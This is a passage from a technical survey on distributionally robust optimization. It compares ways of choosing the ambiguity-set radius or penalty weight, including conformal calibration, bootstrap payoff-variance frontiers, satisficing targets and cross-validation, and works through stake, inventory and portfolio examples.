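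Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the transport distance but divide the outcomes into regions, each with its own budget, so the worst-case distribution cannot use the whole budget in the region where it does most harm. They set the budgets numerically to reach a chosen coverage across a family of distributions, and do not derive a finite-sample guarantee. Users have to choose the regions as well as the radii.

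### Calibrating the radius on past problems

Instead of deriving the radius from a formula, a user with many similar problems behind them can check how large it needed to be. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set margins with guaranteed coverage, makes this precise. Guo applies it to the radius as follows:

1. Fit a rule that predicts the radius of a problem from features such as the sample size and the volatility.
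2. On T separate calibration problems, compute the transport distance between the nominal model and the true distribution, and subtract the predicted radius.
3. Sort these T errors and take the one in position 0.95(T + 1), rounded up.
4. Add it to the predicted radius for the new problem.

If the calibration problems and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the new problem's true distribution with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over problems. In Guo's newsvendor simulations, the set contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

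The method also needs at least 19 past problems to give a finite radius at 95%. With 12, step 3 would use the thirteenth smallest of 12 errors, so the radius is infinite, as happened in Guo's test on historical portfolios. Step 2 also requires the true distribution of each past problem, which is known only in simulations. With real data the user has to substitute something observable, such as the returns that followed.

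Better coverage did not produce better decisions in these experiments. The table gives Guo's results for 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems. Regret is the expected loss above that of the best possible order. The bootstrap estimates the radius by resampling the data.

| Nominal model and radius | Share of sets that contain the truth | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
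| Fitted forecast, predicted radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted forecast, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted forecast, one large fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The last three rows have the same regret because the plain-cost radius does not affect a newsvendor's order. The first row differs because it uses a different nominal model. The newsvendor is an extreme case, but Guo's simulated portfolios gave a similar result even though the radius can affect the decision there. The same four rules covered the true distribution in 0%, 81%, 95% and 100% of problems, by an approximate measure of transport distance, yet their average regrets differed by less than 0.1%.

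Conformal methods also avoid an assumption that the radius formulas need. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the simpler task of finding a threshold that a new score will fall below with high probability. Conformal prediction raises the threshold to a slightly higher-ranked past score, whereas the transport method adds a radius to it. The conformal correction is valid for any distribution, but it can overshoot badly when few scores lie in the upper tail. A well-chosen radius may avoid the overshoot, but certifying that radius requires knowledge of the unknown distribution.

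Held-out data may be more useful for correcting the nominal model than for adjusting the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) proposes a method that calculates, for each observed outcome, the probability the forecast had given to values at or below it. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Where they bunch, the method shifts the forecast and changes how the set measures distance. In simulations and an application to power outages, this led to lower regret than using an ordinary transport set with either the original forecast or a retrained one. The gains were largest when the forecasting model had a systematic error that refitting could not remove.

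## Trading expected payoff against variance

A radius chosen for coverage doesn't account for the expected payoff lost to caution. Gotoh and colleagues calculate how the mean and variance of the payoff on new data change as δ rises from zero, and they choose δ by weighing one against the other. Their main result is that a small δ reduces variance a good deal while lowering expected payoff very little.

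### Why a little caution is cheap

M(x) is the expected payoff of a decision x under the true distribution, and V(x) is the variance of that payoff. Someone with unlimited data and no concern for variance would pick x₀, the decision where M is highest. M is flat at its peak, so a small step away from x₀ lowers it only in proportion to the square of the step. V is usually not flat at x₀, because the choice of x₀ ignored variance, so the same step can lower V in proportion to the step itself.

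A robust decision maker takes such a step. For small δ the penalised objective is approximately M − (δ/(2φ″(1)))V, so the best decision moves towards lower variance by a distance proportional to δ. For a single decision variable this gives

fall in variance ≈ 2Aδ/φ″(1)

fall in mean ≈ Aδ²/(2φ″(1)²)

with A = V′(x₀)²/(4|M″(x₀)|). The constant A is large when the variance is steep at x₀ and the payoff curve is gently rounded there. Because A appears in both formulas, the expected payoff given up per unit of variance removed is about δ/(4φ″(1)) in every problem. Gotoh and colleagues prove the version for several decision variables.

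In the stake example M is x − x²/2 and V is 4x², so A is 16. Under relative entropy the variance should fall by about 32δ and the mean by about 8δ². For Y normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the table gives the exact figures at the robust stake 1/(1 + 4δ).

| δ | Stake | Expected payoff | Variance | Payoff given up | Variance removed | Price of the next unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
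| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 4.00 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.499 | 3.70 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.486 | 2.78 | 2.8% | 31% | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.459 | 2.04 | 8.2% | 49% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 25% | 75% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.16 | 64% | 96% | 0.5 |

The third and fourth columns give the mean and variance of the payoff as δ rises, tracing the payoff-variance frontier. The last column is the frontier's slope, δ/2. The slope is zero at δ = 0, so the first small reduction in variance barely lowers the expected payoff, and each further reduction of the same size lowers it by more.

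The percentages slightly overstate the benefit of the trade, since a 31% cut in variance is a 17% cut in the standard deviation. The approximate formulas also become inaccurate quickly as δ grows. At δ = 0.05 they give a fall in variance of 1.6, but the exact figure is 1.22. At δ = 0.25 they give a fall of 8, when there are only 4 units to remove. They explain the shape of the frontier near its start but are no use for calculating points further along.

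A risk-neutral bettor gains nothing from lower variance itself, but a payoff with less spread is also less sensitive to errors in the model. In the stake example, suppose the bettor has overestimated the mean of Y. The stake of 0.83 has a higher expected payoff than the stake of 1 if the true mean is below 0.92. If the true mean is 0.5, the smaller stake earns 0.07 on average and the larger one earns nothing. If the model is right, the smaller stake earns 0.014 less on average.

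The argument requires that the decision can be changed in small steps. A bettor who must stake either 0 or 1 keeps staking 1 until δ reaches 0.25, then switches to 0, losing the entire expected payoff. If a rule caps the stake at 0.5, values of δ below 0.25 have no effect, because the robust stake would be above the cap.

### What a finite sample adds

A decision based on n observations varies from sample to sample, and when payoffs are concave this variation lowers the average payoff. Caution changes both the size of the variation and how much it lowers the average, so the theorem has an extra term in the mean and another in the variance, both proportional to δ/n. Because of these terms, Gotoh and colleagues say that the effect on the mean is "almost" an order of magnitude smaller than the effect on the variance.

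When the extra term in the mean is positive and δ is small enough, caution raises the average payoff, as in the logistic-regression example in the next section. When the term is negative, caution lowers the average payoff slightly more than the δ² rule suggests. In *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, Gotoh and colleagues point out that robust decisions sometimes vary more from sample to sample than sample-average decisions do, although each robust decision has a less spread-out payoff.

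The theorem assumes independent observations, a payoff that is smooth and strictly concave in the decision, and a new draw from the same distribution as the data. The last assumption matters most for interpreting the frontier, which measures the expected payoff lost through caution when the model is wrong only because of sampling error. Variance is a proxy for the benefit of caution when the model is wrong in other ways.

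### Estimating the frontier by resampling

Nobody can calculate the true frontier without knowing the true distribution. Gotoh and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap, a method that puts the data in the place of the true distribution and draws new samples from them:

1. Choose a grid of weights that includes zero.
2. Draw n observations at random from the n in the data, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
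3. Solve the penalised problem on this resample for every weight in the grid.
4. For each of these decisions, compute the mean and variance of the payoff over the original n observations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. (Gotoh and colleagues used 50 resamples for their portfolios.)
6. For each weight, average the means. Average the variances too, and add the variance of the means across resamples.
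7. Plot the average mean against the total variance, with one point for each weight.

The addition in step 6 accounts for unstable decisions. A rule that picks very different portfolios from similar samples exposes the investor to that variation as well as to the variation in returns. The procedure is simple but can be slow, since 50 resamples and ten weights require 500 optimisations.

A lucky sample inflates the whole estimated frontier. If 25 returns happen to average 1.4, the bootstrap uses 1.4 as the true mean and overstates expected payoffs by a factor of about two. In the stake example this hardly affects the choice of δ, because each weight still gives up nearly the same share of the mean and removes nearly the same share of the variance. Gotoh and colleagues point out more generally that the estimate has to match only the relative shape of the true frontier. If the estimated mean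 and variance were both twice their true values at every δ, the user would still choose the same δ.

They tested the match on an inventory problem with a known true distribution. A newsvendor buys units at 2 and sells them at 30. Demand is exponential, and its mean is 10 with probability 0.7 and 100 otherwise. They drew n = 10, 30 or 50 observations, computed the robust order, drew one further demand, recorded the profit, and repeated this many times. As n grew, the gap between the out-of-sample frontier and the true one shrank roughly as 1/n, and the bootstrap frontier became more similar in shape to the out-of-sample frontier.

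The true distribution shows how flat the frontier is here. The best order is about 150 units. Ordering 120 lowers expected profit by 1.7% and the variance of profit by 27%. Ten observations are very few for this problem, because the sample-average solution is then to order the largest demand seen so far. (The profit has a kink where the order equals demand, so the example is strictly outside the theorem, though expected profit is smooth.)

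The similar shapes of the two frontiers are weaker evidence than they look, because Gotoh and colleagues first rescaled the mean and the variance separately, so that each ran from 1 at δ = 0 to 0 at δ = 100. A bootstrap that estimated the loss in mean at half its true value but got the variance right would match the true frontier perfectly after rescaling. A user who relied on it would lose twice as much mean payoff as expected for each unit of variance removed.

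### The portfolio experiment

The main experiment with real data uses monthly returns on ten industry portfolios from Kenneth French's data library. The investor's payoff is −exp(−R), where R is the portfolio's return. The holdings must sum to one, with each between −1 and 1. Gotoh and colleagues fitted the holdings to only 50 months of returns, from April 1968 to June 1972, so that estimates of the ten-dimensional distribution would be poor.

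Average utility in the bootstrap was highest at δ = 0, so a user who looked only at the mean would choose that value. At δ = 3, the estimated variance was 42% lower and expected utility was 0.07% lower. The variance kept falling quickly up to about δ = 5, and beyond that the losses in mean utility grew. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that a value between 2 and 5 seems reasonable.

The 0.07% loss of expected utility is larger than it looks. Utility of this form is close to −1 for any ordinary monthly return, so even a serious loss of return changes it by only a tiny percentage. With returns written as fractions, the loss is equivalent to about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 points a year. The δ/4 rule supports this reading, since it implies that the monthly standard deviation fell from about 4.7% to 3.6%, which is plausible for a portfolio of shares. Many investors would give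 up that much return for the lower risk.

They then computed the weights that match relative-entropy sets built to contain the true distribution with a given confidence.

| Source of the weight | δ |
|---|---|
| Highest average utility in the bootstrap | 0 |
| Judgement from the frontier | 2 to 5 |
| 90% set | 55 |
| 95% set | 58 |
| 99% set | 63 |

The weights for the three confidence levels are close together and all lie at the very cautious end of the frontier, so a user who can only vary the confidence level never sees the moderate portfolios. The weight δ can be interpreted as extra risk aversion, added to the 1 already in the payoff. Weights of 2 to 5 therefore give a total risk aversion of 3 to 6, while the 95% set gives about 59. Economists rarely consider values above 10.

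This is partly a criticism of one kind of confidence set. A set that bounds only the expected payoff is much smaller. By the rough comparison in the section on sample size, its weight at 50 observations would be about a quarter as large, or about 14, which is still well above the recommended range.

Gotoh and colleagues also tested the portfolios on three later windows of 50 months, between July 1972 and March 1985. In all three, a higher δ gave a lower variance and a lower average utility, which is the trade-off the theorem describes. Robustness therefore did not protect average utility against a changing market in these tests.

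### Other sets penalise other kinds of spread

The variance penalty applies to payoffs above the mean as well as those below it, which is why it undervalued the free lottery ticket in the section on risk aversion. A user who finds this unacceptable can change the ambiguity set.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by the same three researchers and revised in May 2026, extends the frontier to other families of ambiguity sets. It centers on worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst case worsens as the set first expands (see the section on converting a radius). For small sets, a robust objective is approximately the expected payoff minus a multiple of this sensitivity. The sensitivity always measures spread, and the set determines the type of spread. For every set, it is zero only for a constant payoff, doubles when the payoff doubles, and does not change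 when a constant is added.

The table compares the lottery ticket, which pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, with its mirror image, which pays 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 8 with probability 0.1. Both have mean 1 and variance 9.

| Ambiguity set | Spread that it penalises | Lottery ticket | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth divergence with φ″(1) = 1 | √2 times the standard deviation | 4.2 | 4.2 |
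| Total variation | Half the gap between best and worst payoff | 5 | 5 |
| "Budgeted": no probability may rise by more than a factor 1 + ε | Best payoff minus the mean | 9 | 1 |
| Mixture: nominal model with weight 1 − ε, its worst tenth with weight ε | Mean minus the average of the worst tenth | 1 | 9 |
| Every probability must stay between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) times its nominal value | Mean minus the average of the worse half | 1 | 1 |

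The mixture suits someone who fears large losses, because under it the mirror image is nine times as fragile as the ticket. The budgeted set gives the opposite ranking, which is surprising for a method based on the worst case. It lets every probability rise by only a small factor, so the worst-case model raises the probability of all the ordinary outcomes slightly and takes the required probability from the very best one. Each unit of probability moved lowers the expected payoff most when the best outcome is far above the mean.

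*Robustness Measures* shows the consequences in an inventory problem. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, and each unit of unmet demand costs a further 4. The data are 100 simulated demands, about nine in ten from a distribution with mean 10 and the rest from one with mean 100. The sample-average solution is to order 24 units. A chi-square set of radius 1.7 raises the robust order to 44, because the largest losses come from running out when demand is high, while a budgeted set of size 0.45 lowers it to 18. By the chi-square measure, the order of 18 is more fragile than the order of 24.

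A sensible procedure is therefore to plot the distribution of payoffs under the sample-average solution, find the tail of concern, and pick a set whose spread measure covers that tail. If several tails matter, the user can compute several sensitivities for each decision. *Robustness Measures* does this for a portfolio of 30 industries with 1,082 months of returns, where the objective is the average loss in the worst tenth of months. Portfolios from a total-variation set and a budgeted set each achieved the best trade-off for their own measure, and both also lowered the other measure.

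### When caution is expensive

In the same inventory problem, small reductions in sensitivity take a large share of expected profit. A chi-square set of radius 0.114 lowers sensitivity by 10%, from 211 to 190, and expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. Ordering 44 units lowers sensitivity only slightly further, to 186, but cuts expected profit to 3.3, so this second reduction costs more than twice as much as the first.

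The inventory problem loses 22% of its expected profit, whereas in the portfolio experiment a large cut in variance lowered the mean by 0.07%. Much of the difference comes from dividing by the mean. Expected utility in the portfolio problem is close to −1 for reasons unrelated to how good the portfolio is. Expected profit in the inventory problem is 13.2, and the standard deviation of profit is about 149, so almost any change is large relative to the mean. If the shop also had a fixed income of 100, the same loss of 2.9 would be 2.6% of its expected profit, and the best order would not change.

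Comparing the loss in mean with the standard deviation is safer, because a fixed income does not affect the standard deviation. In the inventory example, the loss of 2.9 is about 2% of the standard deviation of profit, and the standard deviation falls by 10%. In the stake example, δ = 0.05 lowers the mean by 0.7% of the standard deviation and cuts the standard deviation by 17%. Measured this way, the inventory trade still gives up about five times as much mean for each percentage point cut from the standard deviation.

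The radius of 0.114 is also about six times 1.92/n, the radius that would bound the expected payoff at n = 100. Near the start of the frontier, the mean falls in proportion to the radius, and the sensitivity falls in proportion to its square root. If these proportions hold here, the smaller radius would lower expected profit by about 0.5 and sensitivity by about 9. The shop could reasonably choose the smaller radius.

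Changing the problem can also flatten a steep frontier. *Robustness Measures* adds a contract that lets the shop return unsold units for 0.75 each, in exchange for an upfront fee equal to the expected refund. The contract offsets part of the loss when sales are low. At an order of 44 units, it lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 with no change in expected profit, and the whole frontier becomes flatter. A real supplier would charge more than the expected refund, which would reduce the gain.

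### Choosing a point on the frontier

The most serious objection to the method is that a frontier does not determine which point to choose. Gotoh and colleagues chose their range of 2 to 5 by judgement, and *Robustness Measures* states that there is no single correct radius.

Under relative entropy, the slope of the frontier at weight δ is δ/2. A user who would give up 0.05 of expected payoff to remove one unit of variance should therefore set δ = 0.1, and needs neither resampling nor the frontier to do so. The frontier is useful to people who cannot state such a rate in advance but can recognise a good trade-off when they see one.

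Choosing the weight at the bend in the curve is not fully objective, because the bend moves with the scale of the plot. Suppose the bettor scales the stake frontier to fit a square and picks the point where its slope is one. This gives δ = 0.25 if the grid of weights runs to very large values, but 0.17 if it stops at δ = 1.

A payoff target avoids having to set an exchange rate between expected payoff and variance. *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* builds on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, and argues that people often find it much easier to state a target than a tolerance for risk. In *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures*, Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2012) describe preferences equivalent to choosing the most demanding level of caution at which the payoff's risk relative to the target is still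 acceptable. For a robust objective, the rule is to take the largest δ at which the worst-case expected payoff still meets the target.

The bettor can find the largest acceptable weight using the table in the section on converting a radius into a weight, which lists the lowest expected payoff for each δ. For a target of 0.25, that weight is about 0.10 and the stake is 0.71.

If the observed returns average 1.5 instead of 1, the bettor uses all the extra room above the target to raise the weight to 0.28, and the stake stays at 0.71. In this example the target determines the stake, and the data determine only whether the target is within reach. The rule is reasonable for a shop that must cover its rent and has no use for more, but poor for anyone who would like to earn more when the prospects are better.

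### Targets relative to the best average payoff

In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2022) drop the ambiguity set. They look for the decision with the smallest k such that, under every model, the expected payoff falls short of the target by at most k times that model's distance from the data. If the distance is relative entropy, this is equivalent to finding the largest δ at which the penalised value reaches the target, with k = 1/δ. They use transport distance instead, so that the bound also limits the shortfall under models with unobserved outcomes.

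Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, follow an earlier suggestion to set the target as a tolerated percentage loss against the best result on the data. In the stake example, with relative entropy and a known standard deviation, a tolerated loss of t gives a stake of (1 − t) times the average return. The stake now rises with the average return, and changing the currency does not affect t.

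| Tolerated loss | Matching δ | Stake when the data average 1 | True expected payoff given up | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.013 | 0.95 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.90 | 1% | 19% |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.80 | 4% | 36% |
| 40% | 0.167 | 0.60 | 16% | 64% |

If the data are right, the bettor gives up much less expected payoff than the tolerance allows, because the tolerance also covers the penalty. The stake is also less sensitive to the choice of tolerance than to the choice of radius. Any tolerance below 100% leaves a positive stake, whereas a radius of 0.125 or more stops the betting. Li and colleagues report the same advantage in their experiments, where results depended less on the tolerance than on the radius of an ordinary robust model. Their method also beat the sample-average solution when samples were small or when the test distribution differed from the training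 one.

Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, extend the approach to curved payoffs such as exponential utility. They find that it can significantly improve on portfolios from ordinary stochastic optimisation, including Markowitz's mean-variance portfolio. They also design their approximations to remain solvable for any target that the sample-average solution can reach.

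A percentage tolerance has the same weakness here as on the frontier, because it depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. Li and colleagues define the target as 1 + ε times the lowest average cost, which works only if costs are positive. In the inventory problem the lowest expected cost is −13.2, so a 10% tolerance would give a target of −14.5, which no order can reach. The shop would have to state its tolerance as an amount of money instead.

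Small samples also inflate the benchmark through the optimizer's curse. With ten observations in the stake example, a tolerance of 20% gives an average target of 0.56, which is more than any stake can earn in expectation. A target set this way therefore determines the amount of caution but is not a forecast of what the decision will earn.

The tolerance does not shrink as data accumulate. Li and colleagues show that, with enough data, the expected loss of their decision lies between the best attainable loss and the tolerated one. A bettor with a fixed tolerance of 20% stakes 0.8 even after a million observations. Someone worried only about sampling error would have to reduce the tolerance as n grows, and the target does not determine how fast.

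## Choosing the weight by held-out performance

To choose the weight by held-out performance, the user fits decisions with several weights and keeps the weight whose decisions earn the most on observations not used in the fitting. This test replaces the judgement about what the user wants that a payoff target or a point on the frontier requires. Machine-learning practitioners choose most of their penalties this way. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that users of transport sets also usually tune the radius on data and rarely take it from a formula.

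### The procedure and its cost

The most common version is K-fold cross-validation:

1. Choose a grid of candidate weights that includes zero.
2. Divide the n observations at random into K groups of equal size, often five.
3. Leave out one group and solve the penalised problem on the rest for every weight in the grid.
4. Compute the average payoff of each decision on the group left out, without any penalty.
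5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every group, and average the K results for each weight.
6. Take the weight with the highest average and solve the problem once more on all n observations.

The bootstrap from the last section serves the same purpose if the user looks only at the mean payoffs and ignores the variances.

With five groups and twenty weights, the procedure requires 101 solves. That takes little computation for the relative-entropy penalty, where each solve is about as hard as an ordinary expected-utility problem. It can be impractical for transport sets, because some common losses lead to subproblems that no known method solves efficiently in every case.

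Meng and colleagues avoid most of these solves by approximating how the best decision changes with the radius. As the radius grows from zero, the best decision moves from the sample-average solution towards the classical robust solution, the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. They replace this path, which may be curved, with the straight line between its two ends. The robust end does not depend on the data, so the user computes it once. For each group left out, the user solves only the sample-average problem and scores points along the line on the left-out observations. With five groups and twenty radii, the method takes one robust solve and six sample-average solves.

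In the stake example, the classical robust solution is to stake nothing. The line from m to zero contains every penalised solution, so the shortcut loses nothing. In other problems, the true path bends away from the line. On a newsvendor problem with several products, the shortcut achieved 85–110% of the median out-of-sample improvement that the exact robust method made over the sample average. Above 100%, the shortcut did better than the exact method. On an appointment-scheduling problem, it achieved 45–70%. The shortcut selects a position on the line rather than a radius, so a user who also wants a guaranteed payoff has to compute the worst case separately.

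### When caution can raise the average payoff

Choosing the weight by average payoff makes sense only if some positive weight can beat zero. With unlimited data from the right distribution none can, because the sample-average solution is then the best decision. With n observations, the term of order δ/n in the theorem of Gotoh and colleagues can change this. Under relative entropy, the change in average payoff on new data, compared with the sample-average solution, is approximately

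Bδ/n − Aδ²/2,

where A is the constant from the last section, and B, which can have either sign, measures how caution changes the cost of variation from sample to sample.

If B is positive, the expression is largest at

δ = B/(An), where the gain is B²/(2An²).

The payoff-maximising weight is therefore of order 1/n, and the resulting gain in expected payoff is of order 1/n². The loss from sampling error is of order 1/n, so the penalty recovers a smaller share of that loss as n grows.

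The stake example gives exact figures when the standard deviation of 2 is known. The bettor stakes sm, where m is the average of the observed returns and s = 1/(1 + 4δ). Since m has mean 1 and variance 4/n, the average payoff on new draws is

s − s²(1 + 4/n)/2.

This is largest at s = 1/(1 + 4/n), which means δ = 1/n. The table compares this weight with the one that matches the two-sided 95% radius, for data with mean 1.

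| Observations | Best weight, 1/n | Average payoff at δ = 0 | Average payoff at δ = 1/n | Weight matching the 95% radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.357 | none (stakes nothing) |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.480 | 0.481 | 0.161 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.061 |

With ten observations, the best weight recovers 29% of what sampling error costs the bettor. With a hundred it recovers 4%.

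For large n, the coverage weight falls only as 1/√n, because it has to keep a lower bound valid. A bettor who wants the highest average payoff does not need that bound. At n = 100, the weight of 0.01 implies a relative-entropy radius of about 0.0002, about a hundredth of the 0.0192 that the coverage rule requires.

It also matters whether the bettor fixes a weight or a radius. A fixed weight multiplies m by a factor below one, which reduces the stake most when m is largest, so stakes vary less across samples. A fixed radius subtracts the same amount from every stake, so it doesn't reduce this variation as long as the stake is almost always positive.

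### Why the extra term can be negative

Suppose the bettor does not know the spread of Y and solves the penalised problem on the data. For small δ the stake is approximately m(1 − δv), where v is the sample variance of the returns. The variance of this stake gives B = 16(1 + skewness/2) for any distribution of Y with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. If the returns are symmetric, B = 16, as before.

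Now let Y be 1.46 with probability 0.95 and −7.72 with probability 0.05, which has the same mean and standard deviation but a skewness of −4.1. A sample with few of the rare losses has both a high average and a low variance, so the penalty cuts the stake least in the samples where m is already too high. The penalty therefore makes the stakes vary more, B is about −17, and in large samples any positive weight lowers the average payoff.

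This is awkward for a method that people adopt because they fear rare losses. In this example, those losses are why a positive weight does not improve the average payoff. The weight still lowers the variance of the payoff, but a criterion based only on the mean does not reflect this.

### A medical data set and a portfolio

Gotoh and colleagues applied the criterion to two real problems and got opposite results. The first is a logistic regression, fitted to 569 patient records with ten measurements each, that estimates the probability that a breast tumour is malignant. The payoff is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the correct diagnosis, so setting δ = 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. They used relative entropy as the penalty and estimated out-of-sample performance from 25 bootstrap samples.

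The average log-likelihood was highest at δ = 0.2, where it was 1.1% better than under maximum likelihood and its variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4 the average was about the same as under maximum likelihood, and the variance was almost 40% lower. They also fitted the model to 285 of the records, using three measurements chosen as the most predictive, and tested it on the other 284. The weights indicated by the bootstrap again did well on the test records.

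The weight of 0.2 is more than a hundred times 1/n, which is consistent with the theory. The theory determines how fast the best weight shrinks as n grows, but the weight's level depends on the constants A and B. These vary with the units of the payoff and with how poorly the data determine the decision.

The second problem is the industry portfolio from the last section, where the criterion selects δ = 0. Gotoh and colleagues call this result striking because they had made the model unreliable on purpose. Uncertainty about the model is evidently not enough for caution to raise the average payoff. They conclude that tuning on the mean alone misses the main benefit of robustness, lower variance. That objection is strong for a user who cares about variance or doubts the model, but weak if the user only wants the highest average payoff and the data source is stable.

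Held-out observations come from the same source as the observations used for fitting, so their scores reflect losses from sampling error but don't indicate whether the source will later change. A user who suspects drift can hold out the most recent data instead of random groups. This tests how well decisions performed after past changes, but it gives only one noisy comparison for each weight.

### Why large gains are impossible in large samples

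The section on sample size mentioned a 2021 proof by Lam that favours the sample-average solution. The proof concerns a decision's shortfall, the gap between its expected payoff and the best attainable one. As the sample size n grows, n times the sample-average solution's shortfall converges to a fixed distribution. Lam shows that, in this limit, other ways of using the data, including robust and regularised objectives, have at least as large a shortfall on average. He also shows that the sample-average solution is at least as good for anyone who considers a shortfall twice as large more than twice as bad.

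The result requires that the observations be independent draws from the distribution that will produce the payoff, and that the number of decision variables stay fixed as n grows. The best decision must also be clear-cut, the payoff curve must be smooth around it, and the alternative method must respond smoothly to small changes in the distribution of the data.

In the stake example, the shortfall of a stake x is (x − 1)²/2, which averages 2/n for the sample-average solution. A weight of c/√n lowers the stake by about 4c/√n, which adds 8c²/n to the average shortfall. This is of the same order as the sampling loss, so it remains significant at every sample size, and no choice of c lowers the average shortfall at order 1/n. A weight that shrinks faster than 1/√n adds nothing at order 1/n, though it may have an effect at smaller orders.

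Lam's theorem therefore does not rule out the gains of order 1/n² described above, or larger gains where its conditions fail, for example when a model has nearly as many coefficients as observations. The logistic regression's gain of 1.1% is consistent with the theorem.

### Optimistic weights

If B is negative, the formula B/(An) gives a negative weight. The objective is then each decision's value under the *best* model near the data, with a penalty for distance. For small weights, this adds a multiple of the variance to the mean instead of subtracting it. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* concludes that a user who allows both signs can always improve on the average performance of the sample-average solution, but that a negative weight makes the expected payoff more sensitive to errors in the model.

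In the example with rare losses, the best weight is about −1.06/n. At n = 100 this raises the average payoff by roughly 0.0009 (0.2%) and the variance by about 9%. Few bettors would accept that trade, especially since the extra stake loses most if the rare losses turn out to be more common than in the data. The optimistic result is more useful as a warning that tuning the objective for the best held-out performance is a different aim from robustness, and that the two can call for adjustments in opposite directions.

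### Whether cross-validation finds the gain

When Y has mean μ, the best weight is 1/(nμ²), so a bettor who does not know μ cannot just set δ = 1/n. If μ is 0.5, for example, the best weight is 4/n. Cross-validation estimates this weight from the data, and its behaviour in the stake example can be worked out for large samples.

With five groups, the selected weight averages about 1.25/n, which is the best weight for a sample of 0.8n observations, the number used in each fit. But the selected weight varies a great deal from sample to sample, partly because it is proportional to 1/m², so the bettor is most cautious when the observed average is low and the stake is already too small. The average payoff is about 39/n² lower than with the sample-average solution, whereas the ideal fixed weight would make it 8/n² higher. At n = 100 the bettor earns about 0.476 with cross-validation, 0.480 with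 the sample-average solution and 0.481 with the ideal weight.

Cross-validation does better when one weight controls many decisions. Suppose the bettor faces several independent returns, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and chooses a separate stake for each but a single δ for all of them. The errors in the selected weight then partly average out. In large samples, five-fold cross-validation beats the sample-average solution with seven or more returns, and with twenty it captures about two thirds of the attainable gain. This is a form of Stein's paradox, the result that shrinking three or more estimates together can beat leaving them unshrunk. The gains remain of order 1/n², but they grow with the number of stakes.

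This may be why held-out tuning has a good reputation in machine learning, where models have many coefficients, and why it is less useful to a shop placing one order.

### Why validated radii often shrink more slowly

Recent simulations in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) seem to contradict the 1/n rule. The paper uses a transport set around the data in a regression that predicts a chosen percentile of an outcome. With thirty predictors and 20 to 2,000 observations, the robust regressions beat the ordinary one, mainly in small samples. This result fits the pattern for problems with many coefficients.

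In a further experiment they varied the sample size from 10 to 10,000, ran 100 trials at each size, and recorded three radii:

- the average radius that five-fold cross-validation selected;
- the average radius that gave the lowest loss on a large test sample;
- the smallest radius at which the robust objective was at least as large as the true loss in 95% of trials.

All three fell at about 1/√n. This rate is expected for the third, which is a coverage radius. The second differs from the example because Zhang and colleagues found the best radius for each sample and then averaged those radii, whereas δ = 1/n is a single weight fixed before seeing the sample.

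The stake example gives the same result under their method of averaging. If the observed average m is above 1, the best weight for that sample is (m − 1)/4, which brings the stake back to 1. If m is below 1, the best non-negative weight is zero. Sampling error in m is of order 1/√n, and no negative weights offset the positive ones, so the average of the best weights across samples is about 0.2/√n. This is 0.02 at n = 100 and 0.002 at n = 10,000, where the best fixed weight is 0.0001. No bettor can use these per-sample weights, because choosing them requires knowing the true mean.

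Averaging does not fully explain the cross-validated radii, since cross-validated weights in the stake example average 1.25/n. Noise may also contribute. The kink in the quantile regression loss makes held-out scores more erratic, and because the search could not select a radius below 0.001, errors in the selected radius push its average up.

The radii also differ greatly in size, even though the rates agree. Zhang and colleagues prove that a radius of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for a guarantee. With thirty predictors, the constant in their formula is above 2,000, so at 10,000 observations the formula gives a radius of more than 20, ten times the largest radius in their search.

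### Validated radii against theoretical ones

A similar gap appears in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026). Their networks learn from simulations to infer a probability distribution over a scientific model's parameters from data. Networks trained on few simulations tend to be overconfident, so Laplante and colleagues train against the worst case in a transport set. They compared three ways of choosing the set's radius on a test problem called Two Moons, with 1,024 simulations.

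| Method | Radius | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that guarantees coverage | 8.90 | almost none |
| Bootstrap estimate of the distance to the truth | 0.129 | 34 seconds |
| Held-out simulations | about 0.001 | over 1,000 seconds |

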